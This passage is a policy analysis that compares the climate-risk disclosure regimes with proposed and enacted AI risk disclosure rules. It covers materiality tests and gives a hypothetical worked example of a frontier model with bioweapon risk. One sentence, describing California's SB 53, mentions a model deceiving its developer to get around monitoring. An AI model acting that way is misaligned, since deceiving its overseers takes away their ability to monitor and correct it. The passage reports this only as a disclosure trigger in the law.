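# Climate-risk disclosure rules as a precedent for AI risk disclosure

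## The four climate disclosure regimes and the problem they addressed

Climate-risk disclosure is a company's public reporting to investors on how climate change could cost it money and what its managers are doing about it. Some firms did this voluntarily for years, each in its own way. Since 2017, regulators and standard-setters have tried to make the reports regular and comparable. The four most important attempts are the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), the standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), and a climate rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that never took effect. People who want AI companies to report on the dangers of their products can learn from this decade of climate experience, some of which is discouraging.

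### Why investors could not see the risk

Much of the reasoning behind these regimes goes back to a speech Mark Carney gave at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, on 29 September 2015. Carney was then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors threats to the financial system for the G20 governments. Insurers had already noticed that their inflation-adjusted losses from weather events had risen, from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year over the decade before the speech. Most of the business world had not reacted, and *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015) tried to explain why.

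Carney argued that the catastrophic losses from climate change will fall too far in the future for today's decision-makers to have reason to consider them. He thought climate change needed this explanation rather than the standard one in environmental economics, the tragedy of the commons, in which many people share a resource and each gains by overusing it. Company managers plan within the business cycle and politicians within the electoral cycle. Central bankers and financial regulators have mandates that limit how far ahead they can act. Carney put the limit at two to three years for monetary policy and about a decade for financial stability. Even credit ratings, which warn investors about risky borrowers, typically covered only the next three to five years. In *A New Horizon*, Carney (2019) explicitly included banks and investors among those whose horizons are too short.

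Each year of delay also means later emissions cuts must be faster and will cost more, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. Carney warned that if regulators wait to act until the losses fall within their ten-year horizon, it may already be too late.

He sorted the losses by cause. *Physical risk* is the risk of loss from climate change itself, through floods, storms, heat and the like. The sea at the tip of Manhattan, for example, had risen 20 centimetres since the 1950s, and work at Lloyd's estimated that this rise alone increased insured losses from Superstorm Sandy in New York by 30%. *Transition risk* is the risk of loss from the response to climate change: new policies, new technologies, markets that turn against a product. Carney's example was fossil fuel reserves. If governments held warming to two degrees, the world could burn only something like a fifth to a third of its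 proven oil, gas and coal, and most of the rest would be worth very little without expensive carbon capture. A company can be safe from one risk and badly exposed to the other. An inland coal mine may have no flood to fear and still lose its whole business to a carbon tax. (Carney had a third category, liability risk, for the chance that victims of climate damage would sue. Later standards mostly speak of physical and transition risk.)

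He worried about how quickly transition risk could materialize. Companies in the exposed sectors, such as oil, mining, power and chemicals, accounted for roughly a third of the world's shares and bonds. If investors marked them all down in the same month, the fall could set off a financial crisis. A slow repricing that began early would do much less harm.

Disclosure was meant to address this problem. If every large emitter published its emissions and its plan for a low-carbon economy in the same form, an investor who expected strict climate policy could sell the companies least ready for it, and a sceptic could buy them. Prices would shift gradually as opinion shifted, and governments could watch the prices and adjust their policies in response.

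Climate reporting was already widespread in 2015. Carney counted nearly 400 schemes for it, and more than 90% of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London exchange, took part in at least one. But some schemes were laws and others were guidance, and some covered only greenhouse gases while others covered the environment more broadly, so investors had plenty of information but could not easily use it to compare two oil companies. Carney proposed that an industry-led task force write one voluntary standard, as a similar group had done for the largest banks after the financial crisis. He rejected the harder option of changing the capital rules for banks and insurers to speed up green investment. He argued that those rules exist to keep the financial system stable and have worked badly when governments used them for anything else.

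This argument has a gap, and Carney saw at least part of it. Better disclosure does not make investors look further ahead. A fund manager whose clients judge her on this year's returns can believe a report about flood risk in 2050 and still reasonably do nothing. Carney said investors would need credible government policy and credible new technology, as well as information, before distant losses would move prices today. He also wanted published guidance on the minimum and maximum carbon price that companies should expect, and stress tests of businesses against severe scenarios. The regimes that followed adopted the disclosure and some of the scenario testing, but none of them could supply the carbon price.

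### From one task force to four regimes

The FSB set up Carney's task force, the TCFD, in December 2015. Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg L.P., chaired it. Its first 29 members came from banks, insurers, asset managers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting and consulting firms and rating agencies, so the standard was drafted by both the people who would write the reports and the people who would read them. The TCFD said the intended readers were investors, lenders and insurance underwriters. Its recommendations of June 2017 divided a climate report into governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, and listed eleven specific disclosures across these four areas. The recommendations were voluntary and open to companies in any sector. Governments could make them compulsory by writing them into law, and in July 2021 the G20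 pledged to promote such requirements. The TCFD disbanded on 12 October 2023, the day it released its sixth and last status report, and the FSB asked the IFRS Foundation to take over monitoring companies' disclosures.

The IFRS Foundation was well placed to take over this work because it oversees the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules govern company accounts in much of the world. In November 2021 it created a second board, the ISSB, for sustainability. Simmons & Simmons' *ISSB issues IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards* (2023) gives the new board's purpose as a "comprehensive global baseline" of disclosure for investors and others in the capital markets. On 26 June 2023 the ISSB issued its first two standards, IFRS S1 on sustainability risks in general and IFRS S2 on climate. Regulation Tomorrow's *ISSB issues inaugural global sustainability disclosure standards* (2023)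 notes that the standards incorporate the TCFD recommendations in full, so a company that had followed the recommendations already had the basic structure of an IFRS S2 report.

The ISSB, like the TCFD, cannot compel anyone to report. Its standards took effect for reporting periods from 1 January 2024, but they bind only where a jurisdiction adopts them, and each jurisdiction decides which companies must comply and may adapt the text to local conditions. According to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026), 35 jurisdictions had adopted them in voluntary or mandatory form by 22 July 2026. In June 2026 Brazil dropped its plan for compulsory reporting in favour of "comply or explain", under which a company must either follow the standard or say why it does not, but a few weeks later South Korea brought more companies into its scheme. The ISSB is still developing standards,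 and IFRS Foundation's *Update on ISSB technical activities* (2026) scheduled a draft on nature-related risks for the last quarter of the year.

The European Union asked for more than either body. It adopted the CSRD in December 2022 as a directive, so member states must write its requirements into national law. A separate document, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), sets out what companies must report. EFRAG, an advisory body to the European Commission, drafted the ESRS, and the TCFD noted that the April 2022 drafts contained requirements matching its own four parts. The EU also added a rule of double materiality, under which companies report both how sustainability matters affect their finances, for investors, and how the company affects people and the environment, which concerns many people who are not investors. The standards cover other environmental, social and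 governance matters as well as climate.

The first companies covered by the CSRD had to report on the 2024 financial year, but the EU cut the regime back before most of the others had started. An amending directive, which the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* summarises, came into force on 18 March 2026. It limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover, and to non-EU companies that turn over more than €450 million inside the EU. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law. The Commission adopted revised ESRS in July 2026. As of December 2026, the CSRD remains in force but covers far fewer companies than the EU first intended.

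The American attempt has fared worst. The SEC, which regulates companies that sell securities to the public in the United States, modelled its March 2022 proposal partly on the TCFD framework and adopted a final rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2025), by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP), summarises the rule's requirements, which resemble the TCFD's. Public companies would have had to tell investors how material climate risks affect their strategy, how they govern and manage those risks, and what climate targets they have. Some large companies would also have had to tell investors about the greenhouse gases from their own operations (Scope 1 emissions) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2), where those figures were material.

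The SEC rule was to have direct legal force. Companies would have put the disclosures in their annual reports and in registration statements, the documents they file before offering securities to the public. Nearly every public company would have had to start by its 2027 financial year. Opponents sued at once. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the courts considered it, and under new leadership stopped defending it in March 2025. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw it, on the grounds that the agency never had the authority to adopt it and that the costs are too high for what investors would learn. The comment period closed on 3 August 2026. By early December the SEC had not completed the withdrawal, so the rule had not been formally removed, but no company has ever had to comply with it.

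All four regimes call for broadly similar climate information under similar headings. They differ mainly in who can compel disclosure and whom it is meant to benefit.

| Regime | Issued by | Who reports | Main reader | Legal force | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD recommendations | Task force under the FSB, 2017 | Any company that chooses to | Investors, lenders, insurers | None of their own | Task force disbanded in 2023; the ISSB standards carry its content |
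| ISSB standards (IFRS S1 and S2) | ISSB, part of the IFRS Foundation, 2023 | Whichever companies each jurisdiction names | Investors | Only where a jurisdiction adopts them | In use and spreading, with some retreats |
| CSRD and ESRS | European Union, 2022 and 2023 | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover; some non-EU companies | Investors and the people a company affects | Binding through national law | In force with a much smaller scope |
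| SEC climate rule | SEC, 2024 | Nearly all US public companies | Investors | Would have bound directly as federal regulation | Stayed since April 2024; withdrawal proposed |

The SEC, the ISSB and EFRAG developed their disclosure requirements in parallel from the same TCFD text and published drafts within a few weeks of one another in the spring of 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | G20 finance ministers ask the FSB to look at climate risk |
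| September 2015 | Carney gives the "tragedy of the horizon" speech |
| December 2015 | The FSB creates the TCFD |
| June 2017 | The TCFD publishes its final recommendations |
| July 2021 | The G20 pledges to promote disclosure rules built on the TCFD framework |
| November 2021 | The IFRS Foundation creates the ISSB |
| March 2022 | The SEC proposes its climate rule; the ISSB publishes its draft standards |
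| April 2022 | EFRAG opens a consultation on the draft ESRS |
| December 2022 | The EU adopts the CSRD |
| June 2023 | The ISSB issues IFRS S1 and IFRS S2 |
| July 2023 | The European Commission adopts the first ESRS |
| October 2023 | The TCFD disbands; California approves two climate disclosure laws of its own |
| January 2024 | The ISSB standards take effect; the first CSRD reporting year begins |
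| March 2024 | The SEC adopts its rule |
| April 2024 | The SEC stays the rule |
| March 2025 | The SEC stops defending the rule in court |
| September 2025 | A federal appeals court puts the case on hold until the SEC reconsiders the rule or defends it |
| March 2026 | The EU's cut to the CSRD comes into force |
| May 2026 | The SEC proposes to rescind its rule |
| July 2026 | The European Commission adopts revised ESRS |

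### Why the comparison with AI arises

People compare AI with climate change because the two risks seem similar. Both are systemic. A flaw in a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and power grids at the same time, much as a warming climate affects every part of the economy. Both are also uncertain, and informed people disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. The gravest harms may arrive after the next earnings report and the next election, which is Carney's horizon problem. Most of the damage would fall on people who neither own the company responsible nor buy from it, so its shareholders have too little reason to pay to prevent it. On this view, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is in roughly the same position as a large oil or coal producer in 2015. It adds to a risk that others will mostly bear, and it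 knows more about its own contribution than they do.

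## The AI disclosure proposals that draw on climate reporting

People have been drafting AI disclosure schemes since at least 2023, and several started from climate-disclosure texts. Some drafters want to fit AI into existing sustainability standards. Others want AI disclosures in the filings that American public companies make to the SEC, and borrow less from climate reporting. None of these proposals is binding yet. California and the EU do have binding rules for frontier AI developers, and New York's take effect in January 2027, but their drafters wrote them more for regulators and the public than for investors.

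### Fitting AI into the sustainability standards

*AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, made an early case for the first approach, arguing that companies should report AI risk as part of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. Witzel and Bhargava worked at NuEnergy.ai, which sells AI governance software and so stood to gain from such rules. ESG reports look further ahead than company accounts and cover assets that accounts measure badly. The paper cites an estimate that intangible assets made up 84% of the S&P 500's market value in 2015, up from 17% in 1975.

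They limited themselves to financial materiality, meaning risks to the company that investors would care about. Their main evidence that AI risk is material was Google's loss of about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error. The drop shows that investors react to AI news, but it is weaker evidence that they care about danger, since the error probably mattered most as a sign that Google was falling behind a competitor.

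Their reading of the SASB Standards has held up better. These standards, which the ISSB now maintains, set out disclosure topics and metrics for each of 77 industries. A company that applies IFRS S1 must consider them. The standard for software and IT services includes metrics such as the number of data breaches, but none for whether a company's AI models are accurate, fair or explainable. Witzel and Bhargava wanted AI added as a topic across industries, because a manufacturer might use it to screen job applicants as well as to run robots. They also raised the idea of a separate standard for AI developers. Companies would report their overall AI policies, their policies for particular uses, and measurements of how well both worked.

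Three years later the ISSB took up part of this. On 22 July 2026 all 12 board members agreed to revise the six SASB Standards for technology and communications companies (ISSB, 2026). The ISSB's staff had given the reasons in *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026). Investors had asked for better disclosure from this sector, which makes up 38% of the S&P Global 1200 index by market value, and revising one sector's standards would take less time and work than the alternatives. The staff listed AI as only one of several pressures on these companies, along with data regulation and the need for energy, water and minerals. But they expected the ISSB to learn about AI from the work, which could help it revise other industries' standards later.

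The staff also considered having the ISSB pick one or more matters, with AI among the candidates, and revise the standards for every industry those matters affected. This was closer to what Witzel and Bhargava wanted. The staff advised against it because they doubted they could gather enough informed comment from so many industries, and feared the new disclosures would fit some of them poorly. So a bank that uses AI to approve loans will get no new AI guidance from this round of work.

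The revision may also miss many of the sector's most valuable companies. Twenty companies account for 74% of the sector's value in the index, and 16 of them are in the United States, which has not adopted the ISSB standards. The next step is an exposure draft, a version for public comment, so companies are unlikely to report under the revised standards soon.

### Partnership on AI's review and draft

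Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, civil society groups and universities, has borrowed the most from climate reporting. It began by checking what companies already disclose. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, November 2025) covers more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 other companies. The table gives the share of companies that covered each topic.

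| Topic | All 50 companies | Technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws or regulations, or of liability | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Risk of cyber breaches, data loss and system failure | 80% | 92% | 68% |
| Effects on privacy and data protection | 68% | 80% | 56% |
| Effects on fairness and discrimination | 64% | 80% | 48% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 64% | 88% | 40% |
| Board discussion of AI | 58% | 60% | 56% |
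| Effects on jobs | 32% | 44% | 20% |
| Harm to the environment | 30% | 48% | 12% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 30% | 44% | 16% |
| Risks and opportunities from suppliers' use of AI | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Views of workers, users and other stakeholders | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Effects on national or global security | 6% | 12% | 0% |

Companies wrote most about the risk of being sued, fined or hacked. They wrote much less about how their AI might harm other people, except on privacy and fairness. Coverage also differed by type of report. Legal risk appeared in 82% of companies' financial reports but in none of their AI reports.

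These figures probably make the companies' disclosure look better than it is. The reviewers counted any mention of a topic, however poor the discussion, and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. They found few numbers and no formal disclosure of the risks of specific AI models. But a low figure does not necessarily mean that companies are hiding something, since a clothing retailer, for example, may have nothing important to report about national security. That explanation is less plausible for technology companies, 88% of which did not mention national security.

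Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) followed in July, as a draft for testing. Any company that develops, deploys or uses AI can follow it, and no company has to. The draft keeps the TCFD's four headings but widens "risk management" to include the company's impacts on others, as the ESRS do. Under the headings it lists ten disclosures, and it suggests some pointed questions for companies to consider:

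- What share of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure?
- How do the company's contracts divide liability among suppliers and customers?
- How serious must an AI problem be before it reaches the board?

Partnership on AI's draft explains how to apply the existing standards to AI, without creating a new legal duty or a new definition of materiality. The ESRS have no standard on AI, but they require a company to write its own disclosure on any material topic they do not cover. A company under the CSRD that judges AI to be material therefore already has to report on it, and the draft suggests what to write. IFRS S1 works in a similar way for risks that could affect a company's prospects. The design is clever because companies can use it without waiting for a legislature to act.

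The weakness is that the company itself judges what is material. Partnership on AI tells companies to disregard any requirement in a standard if the answer would not be material. None of the ten disclosures specifically covers dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A frontier developer could complete all ten without mentioning such capabilities if it judged them immaterial.

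### The SEC's advisers and the commissioners' replies

In the United States the most official proposal came from the Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the SEC. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes for its recommendation on AI, two against and two abstentions. The committee wanted the SEC to issue guidance that would require public companies to:

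- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
- disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does;
- report how they are deploying AI and, where material, its effects on internal operations and, separately, on consumer-facing matters.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee would have put the new disclosures under existing items of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what company filings must contain, and given companies up to a year to prepare. An airline might explain how AI affects its ticket prices, and any company might report on jobs it had cut or staff it had retrained.

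According to the committee's evidence, only 40% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about AI and only 15% disclosed board oversight of it, while 60% saw AI as a material risk. If those figures are right, at least a fifth of the companies saw AI as a material risk but disclosed nothing about it. But such figures depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. The software company Arize AI, for example, found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports in 2024.

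The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee took little from climate reporting beyond the item on board oversight, which resembles the TCFD's governance heading. The securities-law blog freewritings.law found the recommendation closer in spirit to the SEC's cybersecurity rules. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) points out that the recommendation's three requirements do not expressly cover the risks of deploying AI or the effects of AI that other companies deploy. Reddit's shareholders had recently sued over effects of the latter kind, alleging that Reddit played down the damage Google's use of AI was doing to its business.

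SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, before the committee voted. *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025) argues that existing rules already require companies to report whatever is material about AI, and that the SEC should not write detailed requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business". Atkins had gone further two days earlier in a speech at the New York Stock Exchange, where, according to PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*, he said that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas. An AI rule that resembled the climate rule would meet the same complaint.

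Commissioner Hester Peirce was more specific. Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, put four questions to the committee:

- Why is it a problem that disclosures differ, when a company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one?
- Would a rule on board oversight push companies to set up oversight they do not need?
- Why did only the third requirement have a materiality test?
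- Why should the SEC define AI, when the companies using it could do so?

Better drafting could address the last two objections. The committee was already open to letting companies choose their own definition, and it could have applied the materiality test throughout. Peirce's objection about oversight reflects a deeper disagreement. She thinks SEC disclosure rules should not shape how companies behave, whereas many supporters of climate and AI disclosure want them to. She is partly right about differences between companies, since a uniform rule could produce a lot of empty text from those that barely use AI. But investors comparing two large banks still need both to answer the same questions, and a general duty to report what is material does not guarantee that.

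Other commissioners were divided. Mark Uyeda doubted that companies could separate the effects of AI from the rest of their business, while Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat, called the recommendation "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). Her departure soon afterwards left three Republicans and two empty seats. As of May 2026, the SEC had not adopted AI-specific disclosure rules for public companies, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). For now it relies on general rules against misleading investors, which it has used against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do.

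### The cybersecurity rules as a rival model

The AI Disclosures Project, based at the Social Science Research Council, also wants to work through the SEC, but it thinks the SEC's cybersecurity rules are the better precedent. Since 2023, a public company has had to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, using Form 8-K, which is for important news between regular reports. In its annual report, Form 10-K, the company must also describe how it manages cyber risk.

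*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same two duties for AI, an annual section and an incident report. The annual section would cover strategy, governance, risk management and dependence on outside suppliers. The incident report would cover events such as a model mispricing loans, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A change to a model would trigger a report only if it meaningfully affected the business. The paper also calls for SEC guidance on what counts as material, and continued enforcement against false claims.

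Strauss and colleagues cite the TCFD and the ISSB as precedents for the annual section. They say the SEC climate rule successfully organised reporting under the familiar headings, but this overstates what the rule achieved, because it was suspended. The incident report adds to the climate model, which relies mainly on annual reports. Annual reports suit a risk that builds over decades, but an AI system can fail in an afternoon, and without an incident report investors might wait months to read about it.

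Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 to show that companies hide bad news. They had a language model classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and it rated 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. This is suggestive at best. Companies often use the form to announce deals and financial results, so AI filings might sound positive for reasons unrelated to AI, and the paper gives no comparison with other 8-K filings. Their evidence that the cyber rules have worked is also weak. They report that disclosures are faster and more comparable and that companies "appear to be devoting more resources to the problem", but they do not measure either change. Still, the cyber rules took effect, unlike the climate rule, which gives them a large advantage as a model.

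An SEC rule would also be limited because regular reporting duties apply to public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote their paper. The JOBS Act of 2012 had made it easier to stay private by raising the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000, with a lower limit for less wealthy investors. To address this, Strauss and colleagues would count shareholders more strictly and require companies to register once they had raised a set amount privately, perhaps $1 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed to go public, which would bring it under the SEC's regular reporting rules.

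| Proposal | Whom it would reach | What it takes from climate reporting | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witzel and Bhargava, 2023 | Companies that use the ISSB standards | The ISSB's headings and the SASB industry standards | A think-tank paper with no legal force |
| ISSB revision of SASB Standards | Technology companies, where jurisdictions adopt the ISSB standards | Belongs to the same set of standards | Board agreed in July 2026; exposure draft to follow |
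| Partnership on AI | Any company that volunteers | The four headings, and materiality as the ISSB and ESRS define it | Draft for testing, July 2026 |
| Investor Advisory Committee | US public companies | Board oversight, and little else | No SEC rule as of May 2026 |
| AI Disclosures Project | US public companies and the largest private ones | Headings for the annual section; the incident report comes from cybersecurity | No SEC rule as of May 2026 |

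### Laws written for regulators and the public

The laws that already bind frontier developers come from AI safety policy. SEC filings cover risks to a company's investors, while California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers catastrophic risk. The law defines this by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not they are publicly traded. The largest must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

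New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and these companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework and send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, which sees more of this information than the public does.

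These laws and the SEC proposals would require companies to report different events. California requires a report if a model, outside any test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if the episode costs the company nothing. Under the AI Disclosures Project's plan, the company would report it only if it had a meaningful effect on the business. A long outage that cost customers millions would be reportable under that plan but not under California's law. Strauss and colleagues see the focus on financial effects as an advantage because courts and investors already understand them, and regard technical thresholds as arbitrary. But a threshold based on computing power applies before anything has gone wrong.

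The two state laws face federal opposition. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) noted that the Investor Advisory Committee's draft did not mention the Trump administration's push to stop state AI rules. A week after the committee voted, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such rules in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any legislation to override the two laws.

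Partnership on AI's draft includes a table of who uses which kind of report. The table suggests that investor reports cannot replace the safety laws. It rates SEC filings and ESRS statements as of limited use to safety researchers, who rely mainly on incident reports and the technical documents developers publish about their models. It also rates incident reports as of limited use to investors.

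## Deciding whom the reports serve and what counts as material

Anyone drafting a disclosure rule must first decide who the reports are for. No company can publish everything it knows, so each climate regime limits the duty to *material* information, meaning information important enough to affect someone's decisions. What counts as material therefore depends on the reader. A pension fund choosing whether to hold an oil company's shares wants different information from a family living beside its refinery. The TCFD, the ISSB and the SEC designed their disclosures for investors, while the EU designed its disclosures for both investors and people affected by the company's operations.

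### The American, ISSB and EU tests

The American test for materiality comes from a dispute over a merger. Shareholders of TSC Industries voted to sell the company to National Industries, and one of them, Northway, sued because the companies had left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the terms of the deal. An appeals court ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) set a stricter test, under which an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The fact need not be enough to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The justices feared that under a looser test, managers worried about lawsuits would "bury the shareholders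 in an avalanche of trivial information".

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court applied the same test to the buying and selling of shares, and considered how it works for events that may never happen. Basic had falsely denied being in merger talks. The Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on how probable the merger is and how large its effect would be, weighed "in light of the totality of the company activity". It refused to name a fixed point at which talks become material. It also left open how to treat other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, so anyone who applies the formula to an AI disaster is reasoning by analogy.

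The Court kept this test in 2011, in a case against the drug company Matrixx. As Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains, Matrixx had argued that reports of harm from its main product could be material only if they were statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. By the same logic, a few reports of criminals using an AI model could be material before there were enough cases to prove a pattern.

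Under the ISSB standards, a company first identifies the sustainability risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its "prospects", meaning its cash flows, its ability to raise money and what that money costs, whether the effect comes soon or many years from now. It then reports the material information about them. According to IAS Plus' *IFRS S1*, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" that the primary users of financial reports (investors, lenders and other creditors) make based on those reports. As worded, this is a lower bar than the American "substantial likelihood" but a higher one than "might". Both the ISSB and American tests are tests of financial materiality, because they count only the decisions of people who put money into the company.

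The EU's double materiality adds an impact materiality test to the financial materiality test, and a topic is reportable if it passes either one. EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026) gives the current wording, which companies under the CSRD must use from their 2027 financial year.

- *Financial materiality.* A topic passes if its risks or opportunities have, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material influence on the company's development, financial position, performance, cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. EY (2024) quotes ISSB guidance that this test and the ISSB's own should lead companies to report the same information.
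- *Impact materiality.* A topic passes if it relates to the company's material effects on people or the environment, actual or potential, including effects through its products and business relationships. For harm that has not yet happened, the company weighs severity against likelihood. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how widespread it is and how hard it would be to undo, and any one of these can make a harm severe. If the potential harm is to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

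Once a company has judged a topic material, it must still decide which facts about it to report. It must include those that could reasonably be expected to influence investors, or other users such as business partners, trade unions and campaign groups. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) made this rule stricter. EFRAG's draft said companies were not required to report immaterial information, but the final text says they "shall not", with limited exceptions. The concern is that trivial information could obscure what matters, which also worried the US Supreme Court fifty years earlier.

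### One AI risk under each test

An invented example shows how differently the tests for materiality work. Suppose a frontier developer worth $100 billion finds that its new model could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Its safeguards stop most attempts. Its staff put the chance of a disaster at 0.2% a year and expect one would do $500 billion of harm, nearly all of it to people who have never dealt with the company.

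Under the American test, lawyers could argue either way about whether the risk is material. The disaster could bankrupt the company, but the probability is low, and investors routinely hold shares in companies with a 0.2% yearly chance of going bust. Even if the risk is material, what matters to an investor is the threat to the company, so a sentence warning that misuse could lead to lawsuits and new regulation might be enough, even though it would tell a reader almost nothing about the model.

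The ISSB test could lead companies to disclose more. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* gives the example of a drinks company that uses water in a dry region. The company might explain how its water use affects nearby communities, because overuse could damage its reputation, drive away customers or lead to taxes and limits on water. An AI developer could likewise report the weapons risk because it might lead a government to restrict its model. But if the developer reasonably expects no lawsuits, restrictions or lost customers, it does not have to report the risk.

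Under the EU's impact test, the developer would almost certainly have to report the risk, because mass deaths are serious, widespread and impossible to undo. They also plausibly count as a harm to human rights, in which case the developer could not dismiss them as unlikely. It could rely only on safeguards that are already in place and that it can reasonably assume work, not on ones it plans to build next year. It also could not offset the harm against lives its models might save through medical research, because EFRAG requires companies to assess good and bad effects separately.

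| Test | Whose decisions count | Is the weapons risk reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| American (*TSC* and *Basic*) | A reasonable investor's | Arguably, as a threat to the company |
| ISSB | Investors', lenders' and other creditors' | Yes, if it could affect the company's prospects |
| EU impact materiality | Also those of unions, campaign groups and others | Almost certainly, whatever it would cost the company |

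Under all three, the developer still judges for itself what is material, so it could decide that its safeguards have made the danger negligible and leave the topic out. The ESRS partly close this gap because they allow for the possibility that readers may need to know how a company manages a harm even when it manages it well.

### Why well-informed investors might still accept the risk

A disclosure rule written for investors reduces harm through prices. When investors read about a danger, they lower their estimate of the company's value. Its shares fall or its lenders charge more, and its managers reduce the danger to win investors back. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it needs no further government action. But investors respond to the losses they expect to bear themselves, which in the example are much smaller than the total harm.

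*Illustrative calculation, per year:*

- Expected harm to everyone: 0.2% × $500 billion = $1 billion
- Most that the owners can expect to lose: 0.2% × $100 billion = $200 million

Limited liability caps the owners' loss at $100 billion, the value of their shares. So at least 80% of the expected harm has no effect on the share price. The true figure is probably higher, because the owners' expected loss of $200 million assumes that a disaster would always wipe out the company. If a disaster had only a one in ten chance of doing so, perhaps because victims would struggle to prove fault, the owners' expected loss would be $20 million.

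Now suppose a new safeguard would halve the risk and cost $150 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the owners at most $100 million, so managers who act only for the owners would reject it. Better disclosure would not change this, because investors who understood the risk perfectly would also reject it. More patient investors would do the same. Carney attributed inaction on climate change to investors looking only a few years ahead, whereas here the cause is that most of the loss would fall on other people.

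A rule written for the public takes more steps to change what a company does. Journalists, unions, scientists and campaigners learn about the danger. Then customers leave, staff object, or legislators and regulators act, and the company changes course. These readers care about the whole $1 billion, but they have to organise before they can put pressure on a company, whereas a single fund manager can sell shares in an afternoon. The ESRS themselves require companies to change only how they report.

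The ISSB notes that many investors cannot make a company answer their questions and have to rely on what it publishes. People who live near a refinery depend on published information even more, while regulators depend on it much less because the law can entitle them to confidential answers. Confidentiality is an advantage for weapons risks, since a detailed public account of what a model can do might help an attacker. The revised ESRS do not name governments or academics among their other users, though the list is open-ended. Partnership on AI includes both in its definition of impact materiality, which suits AI better because outside researchers are often best able to judge a developer's claims.

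### Investors who own part of everything

Some legal scholars think investors have a larger stake in outside harm than this calculation allows. A large pension fund or index fund, often called a "universal owner", owns shares in thousands of companies. If one of them causes a disaster, the fund also loses money on the others.

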